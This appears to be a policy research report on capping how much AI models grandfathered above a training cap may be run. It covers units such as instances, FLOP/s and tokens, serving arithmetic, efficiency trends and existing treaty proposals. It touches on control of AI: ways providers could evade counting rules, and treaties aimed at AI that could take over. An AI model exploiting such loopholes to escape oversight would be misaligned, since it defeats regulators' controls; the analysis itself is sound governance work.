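# Limits on inference compute and deployment scale for AI models kept in service above a training cap

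## Training caps, grandfathered models and what it takes to run a model

A deployment limit is a cap on how much anyone may run an AI model. It could apply to the number of copies running at once, the computing power they use, or the amount of work they do. Proposals for international agreements to slow or halt the development of more powerful AI focus on new models. They set a training cap, which is an agreed maximum amount of computation that a developer may use to train a model. But models trained above the cap would already exist when it took effect, and many people would depend on them. A deployment limit is one possible way to deal with those models. Few proposals address this directly, so most of the relevant evidence comes from related work on serving models, counting computation and monitoring chips.

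### Training, inference and two units of computation

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to continue a text. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) divides the work on a model into three stages. Pre-training sets the weights by having the model repeatedly predict the next piece of text across trillions of words. Post-training adjusts them further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its weights are changed to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In deployment, the finished model does tasks for users.

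Training means pre-training and post-training together. Inference means running the model to produce output, which leaves the weights unchanged. The two overlap in reinforcement learning, because the model has to run to make its attempts. Ord notes that xAI reportedly used about as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training. It makes sense for a cap to count the runs made during reinforcement learning as training, because they end in changed weights.

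FLOP (floating-point operations) measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures speed, as the number of operations per second. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research organisation whose governance team has drafted an example treaty. According to its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, 16 Nvidia H100 chips would need 730 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip. With 16,000 chips, the same work would take under 18 hours. A cap in FLOP would treat both projects the same, but a cap in FLOP/s could block the larger cluster and allow the smaller one. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert hardware into H100-equivalents by dividing its processing performance by that of one H100, as AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* does.

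### Why agreements would cap training compute

MIRI would rather limit dangerous capabilities directly, but nobody knows what a model can do until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. A developer can, however, work out the FLOP of a training run before starting it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that the figure is easy to calculate and hard to game, since a developer who cuts computation to stay under a threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. Outsiders can verify it, at least in principle, because large training runs need many specialised chips. Training compute also tracks cost, a point MIRI takes from a study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), *Training Compute Thresholds*.

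The weak part of this case is the correlation between training compute and capability, which looks weaker now than it did in 2024. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models his company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that he attributed many of the recent gains to better algorithms. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and thinks the recent trend is faster. A fixed cap therefore permits stronger models every year, unless the agreement also restricts research on algorithms, as MIRI's would.

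Some people at the AI companies have discussed pretraining loss as an alternative to training compute. It measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The choice between the two measures hardly matters for existing models, because both are settled before a model reaches its users and neither changes with the number of people who use it.

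### Grandfathering and the gap it leaves

A grandfathered model is one that a developer trained above the cap before the cap took effect, and that the agreement allows to stay in service. Under MIRI's draft, people could keep using older models trained with more than its cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, and could post-train them up to a lower limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full treaty, which is meant to stop the advance of AI while keeping the benefits of what already exists.

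Today's leading models used far more training compute than that cap allows, though the exact amounts are uncertain. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) notes that companies almost never publish training compute for their leading models, and that outside estimates can be wrong by as much as a factor of 30. McCandlish's statement gives a ceiling for most Claude models of 2026 but no figure for any one of them. In a LessWrong discussion of the statement, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov reads it as leaving room for the largest models to have used more. He assumes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. That is 300 times MIRI's cap. It is one outsider's guess, but not an implausible one, since the largest training run known to the research group Epoch AI, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if Nesov's figure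 were 30 times too high, the model would still have used ten times the compute the cap allows.

Once an agreement has grandfathered a model, the training cap does not limit how much it is run. The same weights can run as one copy or a million, and each copy can spend two seconds or two weeks on a problem. Scher and colleagues write that if a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running already existed, controls would have to cover inference as well as training, and controls on inference would be more invasive. Their 2025 plan relies on stopping before that point, but an agreement signed now would grandfather models that are a year more advanced.

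### How a provider serves a model

A model's weights must be loaded onto chips before it can run, and how providers do this determines what a deployment limit could count. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because its design is public, although it is an old model, from 2024. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it too would need grandfathering under MIRI's cap.

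To run a model, the provider first copies its weights into the chips' memory. Llama's 405 billion weights take up 405 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the provider has to spread the weights over several chips, typically eight. Each loaded copy of the weights is called a replica.

When a request arrives, software splits the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The replica processes all the request's tokens together and stores intermediate results for each in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. *AI 推理如何創造新的記憶體需求？* (TechNews, 2026) describes this cache as an agent's working memory and reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, counts memory management among the hardest problems in AI infrastructure.

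The model then generates the answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips run through the weights once and add the new token to the text before the next pass. Reasoning models first write out long working, much of which the user may never see. These hidden reasoning tokens take the same computation as visible ones, and a model can generate thousands of them before giving a one-line answer.

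Doing this for one user at a time would leave the chips mostly idle, because fetching the weights from memory takes far longer than the arithmetic for a single token. Providers therefore batch requests, so a single pass through the weights yields the next token for dozens or hundreds of users. According to a Tom's Hardware article on the InferenceMax benchmark, a provider gets the most tokens out of each chip by serving many clients at once. Each client then waits a little longer for every token.

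Each of those clients has a separate instance, meaning a running conversation or agent with its own working memory. Llama stores this memory in a cache that takes about half a megabyte per token. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, and the weights leave 235 gigabytes free, enough for roughly 450,000 tokens. One replica can therefore hold about 450 instances with 1,000 tokens each, or four instances with 100,000 tokens each. A limit on "the number of copies" needs to define a copy, for example as a replica or an instance.

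Long texts are becoming normal. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and humans 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already processed. Caching this text means the chips don't have to process it again, but the cache has to stay in memory.

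### What one token costs

A common approximation is that producing a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, because the chips multiply each of those parameters by a number and add the result to a running sum. Llama uses all its parameters for every token, so a token takes about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Many newer models use only some of theirs. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, is larger than Llama, with 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. Each token therefore takes about 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's figure.

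The rule leaves out the work of comparing each new token with every earlier token in the text, which grows with the text's length. For Llama, this work adds little in a short chat, but at about 100,000 tokens it takes as much compute as applying the weights, so the true figure is double what the rule gives. Some newer designs reduce this work. The rule also leaves out the time chips spend waiting for data from memory or from each other, which often limits inference speed. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore compares inference hardware on memory and on the links between chips as well as on FLOP/s.

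Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing speed grew 2.6-fold. A limit that counts only arithmetic, such as a ceiling in FLOP/s, would have missed much of the growth in capacity.

### From the training cluster to millions of instances

The chips that trained a model can afterwards run a very large number of instances of it, mainly because training has to be fast. To get through trillions of tokens in a couple of months, a developer needs a cluster that handles millions of tokens per second, while a single conversation needs only a few dozen. Training also takes more compute per token, about 6 FLOP per active parameter. The prediction takes 2, as in inference, and working back through the model to calculate how each weight should change takes about 4 more. For Llama,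 6 FLOP times 405 billion parameters times 15.6 trillion training tokens gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is Epoch AI's figure.

Meta trained Llama on up to 16,000 H100s, each sustaining around 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, the same cluster could in theory produce 8 million tokens per second. That is enough for 160,000 instances if each writes 50 tokens per second, much faster than anyone reads. Memory sets a tighter limit. The cluster has room for 2,000 replicas of the model, so each replica would have to hold 80 instances, with fewer than 6,000 tokens of text per instance. That is enough for a chat, but if the instances are agents that each keep 100,000 tokens in working memory, the cluster could run only about 8,000 of them.

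This is a rough calculation for an old model on old chips. Newer chips have more memory, newer models tend to have fewer active parameters for their size and more compact caches, and clusters have grown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies of it, a figure that Ord adopts. Epoch AI has separately estimated that OpenAI's computing power could support about 7 million "digital workers".

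A provider can also run a model on chips beyond those used to train it. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents future hardware could run, based on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million simultaneous frontier-model agents on memory shipped through 2027, or billions if they ran on efficient open models. Delays in building data centres could push the date back, but a training cap alone would leave all of that hardware free to run grandfathered models.

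The number of instances a provider can run also depends on how much computation each one uses. Ord calculates that if a provider uses 100 times as much computation on every task to get better answers, the same chips can serve only 1% as many tasks at once. A provider with a fixed stock of chips has to choose between running more instances and giving each one more computation, so a limit on only one of these would let it put its chips into the other.

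## What could be limited: instances, computing speed, total computation, volume of use or effort per task

Because of this trade-off, the effect of a deployment limit depends heavily on its unit. An agreement could cap the number of instances running at once, the FLOP/s available to the model, the total FLOP used to run it in a given period, the tokens or requests it processes in that period, or the compute used per task.

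### Five limits and what each leaves free

A cap on concurrent instances limits how many conversations or agents can run at once. This restricts parallel work, such as agents probing many computer networks at the same time. The provider can still run each instance faster, let it reason for longer and give it a new task as soon as it finishes the last.

A cap on computing speed limits the FLOP/s that providers may devote to the model. Drafters would have to say whether they mean the chips' rated peak or the arithmetic the chips actually perform, which is often a third of the peak or less. Either way, the cap jointly limits the number of instances and the effort per instance, and the provider decides how to divide the computing speed between them. Because the cap applies at every moment, providers can't save unused capacity from a quiet week for a later surge in demand.

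A cap on total computation is a budget in FLOP for a day, a month or a year. It limits how much work the model does in that period but allows surges within it. A provider with ten times its usual number of chips could use up a month's budget in three days. Shorter periods leave less room for surges, and a budget per second would be a cap on speed.

A cap on volume limits the number of tokens or requests. A model with frozen weights does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token, so a token cap limits much the same thing as a FLOP cap. Providers already count tokens for billing, and Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that fifteen of twenty mechanisms for governing inference have components in commercial use. Requests are a much weaker unit, because one request may be to translate a sentence and another to do a week of programming. A token cap also has to include hidden reasoning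 tokens, or the provider could let the model do almost unlimited work without exceeding the cap.

A cap on compute per task limits how much computation a model can use on one task, but not the number of tasks. It is the only one of the five limits aimed at how well the model does on a single hard problem, where extra computation often improves the answer. It also requires a definition of a task, which is difficult because a user who reaches the cap can split the problem into parts and paste the results of one part into the next.

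These quantities are tied together by simple arithmetic:

computing speed = instances × computing speed per instance

An instance's computing speed is the number of tokens it processes per second times the FLOP each token takes. Total computation over any period is the number of tasks times the average compute per task. Ord gives the example of tasks that each take 100 times the compute, so that the same total covers only 1% as many. He adds that one could equally describe the systems as running 100 times slower. Either way, the amount of AI work done per day falls by the same factor. Amodei puts current AI at 10 to 100 times human speed, so a model that needed 100 times more reasoning to reach a given level might work no faster than a person.

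A cap on computing speed limits the product on the left of the equation, while a cap on instances limits only one of the factors on the right.

### One model on 10,000 chips

Suppose a grandfathered model has 100 billion active parameters, so that each token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Its provider runs it on 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, which is about the speed of an H100. Together they have a peak of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If 30% of that goes into the model's arithmetic, the chips perform 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and produce 15 million tokens per second. In each of the five units, this comes to:

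| Unit | The same 10,000 chips |
|---|---|
| Concurrent instances | 300,000, at 50 tokens per second each |
| Computing speed | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at peak, 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s performed |
| Total computation | 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP per day |
| Volume of use | 1.3 × 10¹² tokens per day |
| Compute per task | 130 million tasks per day at 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP (10,000 tokens) each |

If each task takes a million tokens instead of 10,000, the chips complete only 1.3 million tasks a day, and an instance needs five and a half hours for a job that used to take just over three minutes. The first four rows do not change, so an inspector who watched only those would not notice that the provider had moved from quick answers to long investigations.

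The table also shows why drafters can't reuse a training cap's number as an inference limit. The example's chips perform 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's limit for an entire training run, in about four days of ordinary service.

The 30% is the most important assumption. Engineers call it model FLOP utilisation, which *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, defines as the FLOP/s that go into the model's computation divided by the chips' peak. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026), a paper on planning inference systems, uses 30% for an H100 generating text and 45% for one reading a prompt, based on published benchmarks. For text generation on two other Nvidia chips, it uses 18% (the older A100) and 8% (the cheaper L40S). So 30% is a fair figure for an H100 but not for hardware in general.

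*Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) describes a case in which utilisation is much lower. An Nvidia H20 chip generating text for 64 users at once performs about 11 operations for every byte it fetches from memory, but it would need to perform 74 to keep its arithmetic units busy. Even when it uses 80% of its memory bandwidth, it therefore uses only 12% of its arithmetic capacity. At 12% utilisation, the 10,000 chips in the example would produce 6 million tokens per second and run 120,000 instances.

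The other assumption, 50 tokens per second, is somewhat fast. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that, among companies serving DeepSeek-R1, one in the middle of the range delivers about 35 tokens per second to each user. At that speed, the example would run 430,000 instances.

The calculation treats reading and writing as equally demanding and assumes that demand is steady day and night. It also leaves out the extra arithmetic for long texts and the limits of memory. Suppose the model's weights take up 400 gigabytes on each group of eight 80-gigabyte chips, leaving 240 gigabytes for working memory. If the instances are agents that need 10 gigabytes each, a replica can hold 24 of them, and the whole cluster 30,000. That is a tenth of the number in the table, although the chips and their peak FLOP/s are the same. A conversion between units is therefore valid only for a particular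 model, kind of chip and mix of work.

### One connected system or all copies together

Any of these limits could apply to each connected system separately or to all copies of the model together, with very different effects.

A cap of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on any group of chips joined by fast links would allow 1,000 of the example's chips per group. The provider could split its 10,000 chips into ten groups and run almost as before, because an instance needs only the chips that hold its replica. Ord notes that inference does not require the single huge data centres that large pre-training runs do. Splitting substantially reduces output per chip only when the groups are very small. Patel and colleagues compared racks that link 72 Nvidia chips with servers that link eight chips of the same generation. At 60 tokens per second per user, each chip in the larger system produced nearly three times as many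 tokens. A cap would have to limit each system to a few dozen chips to have much effect on ordinary service, and even then the provider could add more systems.

A limit per system might still be useful against a concentrated effort, such as a huge team of agents working on a single problem. But agents can cooperate by sending each other short text messages over an ordinary internet connection, so a rule that defines a system by how its hardware is wired together would miss a team spread over ten buildings.

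The appendixes to Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, which give background to his proposed limit on FLOP/s, instead define the boundary by cause and effect. For any output of an AI, he counts every computation that could have changed it. That includes the work of other models whose output the AI used, traced back to the point where a human significantly changed the input. This handles the ten buildings correctly, but it would be very hard to apply because someone would have to record which agents read which messages.

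A limit on all copies together restrains the total, however the provider arranges its chips. Adding up the total is difficult because several cloud companies may serve the same model, so the agreement needs a central tally and a way to divide the allowance among them. If the concern is a model's total effect on the world, I see no substitute for an aggregate limit, and a cap on each system could at most supplement it.

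### Hard cases for the counting rules

Agents that start helper agents complicate limits on two of the units, instances and compute per task. If an agent divides a job among 20 helpers, there are 21 instances, although the user sees one. A cap on compute per task has to include the work of all 21, or anyone could evade it by delegating. Limits on FLOP/s, FLOP and tokens need no special rule, because those totals already include the helpers' work.

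A cap on instances has to specify whether idle agents count. An agent that has started a long software test may wait minutes for the result, performing no arithmetic. Its working memory can stay on the chip, or the provider can move it to cheaper storage and use the space for another agent. If the rule counts only instances that are processing tokens, and agents spend two-thirds of their time waiting, the example's chips could support 900,000 agents under a cap of 300,000. If it counts every open instance, a forgotten chat window uses as much of the allowance as a busy agent. Counting active instances seems better to me, but it makes the cap behave much more like a cap on computing speed.

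Batching changes how many tokens a chip produces per second without changing the arithmetic per token. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extreme example using a small model, Qwen3-8B, and the same 256 mathematics questions throughout. Software that handled one question at a time produced 24 tokens per second, fixed batches of 32 raised this to 654, and a modern serving program reached 13,393. No serious provider would use the slowest method, so the room for improvement in practice is far smaller than this 550-fold gap, but a cap on chips or on their peak FLOP/s would permit all three methods.

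Providers can also use smaller batches to make each instance faster. Patel and colleagues describe a "fast mode" that Anthropic sold for Claude Opus 4.6, which ran at about 2.5 times the speed for 6 to 12 times the price and, they explain, required no new hardware. If price is proportional to cost, the chips in the example would produce between a twelfth and a sixth as many tokens in such a mode, and would run 10,000 to 20,000 instances at 125 tokens per second. Under a tight cap on instances, a provider with spare chips would have good reason to use smaller batches.

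Cached text makes a simple token count misleading. Suppose an agent calls the model 30 times during a job, and each call includes the same 50,000 tokens of instructions and history. The total is 1.5 million tokens, but with caching the chips process the repeated text only once. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) explains that the company's agent software adds new material only at the end of the history, so the beginning stays identical and the saved results remain valid. A token cap that counted cached text in full would count 30 times the arithmetic the chips performed on that text. Leaving cached text out would also be wrong, because it still takes up memory and adds work to every new token. Counting new input, cached input and output at separate rates would come closest, and providers usually set their prices this way.

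Lower-precision arithmetic makes it unclear what counts as a FLOP. Chips can store and multiply numbers in 16, 8 or 4 bits, working faster with fewer bits. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), which concerns training, divides the work done in 4-bit arithmetic by the chip's 16-bit peak and warns that the resulting utilisation can exceed 100%. A provider using lower-precision arithmetic could likewise stay under a cap stated in 16-bit peak FLOP/s while performing more operations than the cap appears to allow.

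Lower precision can increase throughput enough to matter. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) reports that an H100 using 8-bit numbers produced over 10,000 tokens per second, while an A100 using 16-bit numbers produced about 2,200. The paper attributes a factor of 2 to 2.3 of this difference to the lower precision together with better batching. An agreement could weight each operation by its number of bits. It should also state that a compressed copy still counts as the grandfathered model, even though rounding the weights changes them slightly. In tests by Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 scored very slightly better with 8 bits than with 4.

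Speculative decoding affects a limit differently depending on the unit in which the limit is set. A small draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those that match its own predictions. If the large model in the example processes four positions per pass and produces three usable tokens, it performs 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP for those three tokens, a third more per token than without the technique. The chips still produce text faster, because the extra arithmetic uses capacity that would otherwise sit idle while they wait for memory. NVIDIA reports that the technique tripled the output of each chip for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens per second. Speculative decoding therefore uses up a budget of performed FLOP faster, makes no difference to a token budget, and lets a capped number of chips produce more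 text.

A cap on the number of chips becomes looser with each new generation, and a cap on peak FLOP/s only partly corrects for this. The chips in Nvidia's newer racks have a 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about two and a half times that of an H100, but Patel and colleagues measured up to 65 times as much output per chip with the same 8-bit arithmetic. The largest gains were at high speeds per user, where the older chips perform badly. At a more ordinary 40 tokens per second per user, they still found that the newer chips produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar, despite their higher cost.

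Arms control has used crude units before. The *New START Treaty*, a 2010 nuclear agreement between the United States and Russia, counted the actual number of re-entry vehicles on each missile but counted each deployed bomber as one warhead. A bomber can carry many more, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* points out, so the rule gave up accuracy to make counting simple. A deployment limit could similarly count each replica as a fixed number of instances, say 240, which is the average in the example if eight chips hold one replica. The analogy is imperfect because a bomber's capacity changes little over its lifetime, while new software can double a replica's within months.

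### How much looser a fixed limit gets each year

Published figures on the price of inference seem to imply that any fixed limit would soon be worthless. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score on six benchmarks fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a bundle of benchmarks, fell by a median factor of 73 per year. This estimate is very sensitive to method. Weighting the trends by their statistical precision gave 32,000, and excluding one outlying score level gave 27.

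Little of this fall applies to a model with frozen weights, because both analyses follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score. In Epoch AI's data, the cheapest model to reach 86% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was GPT-4 in March 2023, at $37.50 per million tokens. By February 2025 it was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.18. Customers got the lower price by switching models, while a provider still running the original GPT-4 would have benefited only from better chips and serving software.

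*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the relevant number, finding that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5 to 10 times per year between April 2024 and November 2025. To remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, the paper looks only at models with downloadable weights, which sell close to cost because any company can offer them. Dividing out the falling price of hardware as well leaves a factor of about 3 per year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the same estimate as 3.22, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. Even this is probably too high for a grandfathered model, because Gundlach and colleagues include gains from better training data, distillation and more efficient model designs, all of which produce a new model.

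For frozen weights, the best evidence comes from tests of the same model on the same chips at different times. NVIDIA published such a comparison in April 2026, using results from the industry benchmark MLPerf that were six months apart and differed only in the software used. In the test that imitates live users, output per chip rose 2.77-fold for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.52-fold for Llama 3.1 405B. In the test without time pressure, it rose 1.68-fold and 1.21-fold, respectively.

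Extrapolating the larger figures would be a mistake, because the earlier results were the first submitted for that chip, when engineers had barely begun to tune their software for it. Patel and colleagues saw the same pattern across many chips. On Nvidia's B200, output doubled at some speeds within about four months. On the H200, an older chip, one widely used setup did not improve over a similar period, because it was already close to its theoretical maximum.

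New models go through a similar phase of rapid gains. NVIDIA claims that the cost per token of gpt-oss-120b fell fivefold in the two months after the model's release, and *Nvidia says software cuts DeepSeek V4 token costs fivefold* (Tarre, 2026) reports a similar claim for about a month of work on DeepSeek V4. These are the vendor's own best cases. Most grandfathered models would be past this phase by the time an agreement took effect, but moving them to new chips would start it again.

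Prices are weaker evidence of running costs for closed models, because providers set them partly for commercial reasons. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% in June 2025, eight weeks after release. *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro*, the company's announcement (edwinarbus, 2025), credited better serving software and called it the "same exact model". Ted Sanders, an OpenAI research manager, confirmed that the weights had not changed (quoted in Willison, 2025). The price of using one set of weights can therefore fall to a fifth within two months. OpenAI may also have accepted a lower margin, so it is unknown how much the running cost fell.

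A price cut in July 2026 illustrates the difference. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80% three weeks after launch. It credited efficiency gains, but it was also under pressure from cheap Chinese models. It cut the price of the mid-range version by 20% and left the price of the strongest version unchanged. OpenAI's engineers say that better low-level code reduced serving costs by 20% and that a better draft model for speculative decoding raised efficiency by more than 15%. Together these give roughly 1.4 times as much output for the same money, well short of the fivefold change in Luna's price. The true gain was larger than 1.4, because the engineers say better load balancing also "dramatically" reduced costs, though they give no figure.

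Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half*, reports that OpenAI engineers more than halved the cost of running existing models. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* adds that the saving applied to visitors without an account, who can use only a few features, and may not carry over to the full product. Falling list prices can also understate progress. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* notes that the makers of closed models tend to leave the prices of older models unchanged, even if serving them has become cheaper.

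I guess from all this that an established model's output on an unchanged set of chips grows by 0 to 100% per year. The 50-fold and 73-fold figures can't be used to estimate this growth. Physical limits also suggest modest gains. As long as the weights stay the same, each new token takes about the same arithmetic, so better software can mostly just keep the chips busier. Chips that run at 30% utilisation could at best produce 3.3 times as much with the same kind of arithmetic. Larger improvements have to come from lower precision, processing less text or new hardware.

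How much efficiency gains loosen a limit depends on its unit. A cap on the number of chips loosens with every improvement in software or hardware. Higher utilisation loosens a cap on peak FLOP/s but not a cap on performed FLOP. Faster serving does not loosen a token budget, but users can learn to get more out of each token. OpenAI describes agent software that loads tool descriptions only when the model needs them and cuts off long tool outputs at 10,000 tokens by default. Both let the same model finish more jobs on the same token budget. If the agreement allowed some post-training, as MIRI's draft would, developers could also train the model to take a shorter path through each task. OpenAI says it did this for GPT-5.6.

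### Adjusting the limit over time

If output per chip doubles every year, a cap on chips that suits its purpose in the first year allows eight times as much use after three years. The agreement could include a schedule for lowering the cap, but the schedule could be badly wrong. The estimate of a 3.22-fold gain per year implies a 33-fold gain over three years, while the ends of its 90% interval imply gains of under 4-fold and about 300-fold. A schedule based on the 33-fold figure might leave users with a small fraction of the service they had if gains were slow, or let use grow ninefold if they were fast.

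Measuring the gain and adjusting afterwards would be safer. Inspectors could run each grandfathered model on a standard set of tasks every six months, with the best software available, and record the output per chip. In the example, each chip produces 1,500 tokens per second. If that rose to 3,000 in a later test, the allowance would drop from 10,000 chips to 5,000, and users would still get 15 million tokens per second. Aguirre's proposal similarly lets an international agency lower its limits to compensate for better algorithms.

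MLPerf already provides much of the method, and NVIDIA writes that the organisation behind it is developing a new version to test deployed services under realistic traffic. The main difficulty is that a provider would have a reason to hold back its best software from any test that determines its allowance. Inspectors could compare the test results with the provider's billing records and ask the provider to explain any large gap. A full correction would also reduce the reward for making a model more efficient, although the provider would still save on electricity and could use the freed chips for other models.

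A limit on total tokens or total FLOP performed would avoid most of these adjustments, because faster serving does not increase the amount of use it allows. But checking it depends on records from inside the provider's systems, whereas an inspector can count chips in person.

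## What existing proposals and laws say about running existing models

None of the main proposals for an international agreement sets a quota for grandfathered models in any of these units. Most limit training and let people run existing models as much as their hardware allows. Two also set a ceiling in FLOP/s, and one would slow the growth of hardware, which would limit the total use of all models.

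### Free use in monitored data centres

MIRI's draft treaty (Scher et al.) is one of the more permissive proposals. It sets three thresholds for training and one for the size of an unmonitored group of chips, but none for inference. Any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s has to be in a declared data centre, where inspectors check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. An earlier version of the draft, *Chip Use Verification* from *If Anyone Builds It*, compares this to nuclear safeguards, which let a country without nuclear weapons keep nuclear material if inspectors can confirm that its use is peaceful. Only the kind of work matters, so a data centre could run a grandfathered model on 100 chips or 100,000 and still comply.

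The permission depends on verification. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the draft requires the owner to switch chips off if inspectors can't establish what the chips are doing. A provider could therefore lose the ability to run a model because verification failed, but not because it ran the model too much.

Scher and colleagues would leave existing models in use because they want to preserve the benefits of current AI and because they doubt that a ban on use would work. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025 and had released the weights of many of them. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies, so the draft agreement restricts large modifications to the models instead. The second reason is much weaker for closed models such as Claude, because the provider controls the servers that hold their weights.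 An agreement could therefore limit the use of closed models even if it could not limit the use of open ones.

The draft also bans states from deploying artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A grandfathered model that met this definition would be illegal to run. The draft has no intermediate step, such as a smaller allowance, for a model that falls short of the definition but that inspectors find worrying. In an emergency, its technical body can immediately tighten the training thresholds, the permitted size of unmonitored clusters and the limits on research, for up to 30 days, but the draft has no inference threshold to tighten.

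In late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their proposed agreement would probably suffice if states adopted it soon, but they recognise that it might not. They would want controls on inference for models that are dangerous just to run, and for any model that could do a substantial part of AI research, since it might discover algorithms that make up for the restrictions on hardware. They say only that these controls would be more invasive. They also mention inference scaling, which OpenAI's o-series models made prominent, as an early sign that progress may come to depend less on huge training runs.

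*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, also leaves existing models in use. The project's *AI 2040* announcement describes it as a recommendation in the form of a scenario, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries begin by declaring their hardware and pausing all new training runs. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, they would probably verify the pause by checking that the chips do only inference. The chips could therefore still run existing models. In *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, Buteau also interprets the plan as keeping existing systems available for products and safety work.

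Training later resumes under a ceiling on capability that the two countries raise together. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, says the result would be millions to billions of AIs at the level of top human experts, running in closely monitored data centres. None of these accounts mentions a limit on the number or use of existing models. The plan has more than a dozen supplements, so the summaries may omit a minor provision, but a tight quota on today's models would seem odd in a plan that allows billions of stronger ones. Such a quota might also be hard to check, because data centres that serve customers would keep their activity private, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo.

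Even some people who want much stricter rules would allow unrestricted use of existing models. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter calls for a blanket ban on creating and deploying new models but would let companies keep offering those already in wide use. He thinks such models probably won't contribute to a loss of human control, however people combine or configure them. Wide use is evidence of safety that a new model lacks, but it covers only the number of copies and the compute per task that providers have tried so far, and a training cap would let both grow.

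The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a domestic rule that would increase inference by requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their compute, such as 70%, on serving customers. This would leave less for research. The post also suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This second rule would do little to limit grandfathered models, because companies could use all of them for AI research nine months after the last one finished training.

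### Limits on speed

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes capping both how much computation goes into an AI and how fast it runs, to stop AI from becoming too powerful and from "operating too quickly". Aguirre argues that superintelligent systems could work hundreds of times faster than people and form groups larger and more effective than any human organisation. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, he proposes initial limits of 10²⁷ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which he thinks would together probably prevent a runaway to superintelligence.

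The speed limit applies to the inference compute rate, which the appendixes to Keep the Future Human define as the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time since the previous output. A single chat with the model in the earlier example runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s, one ten-millionth of the limit.

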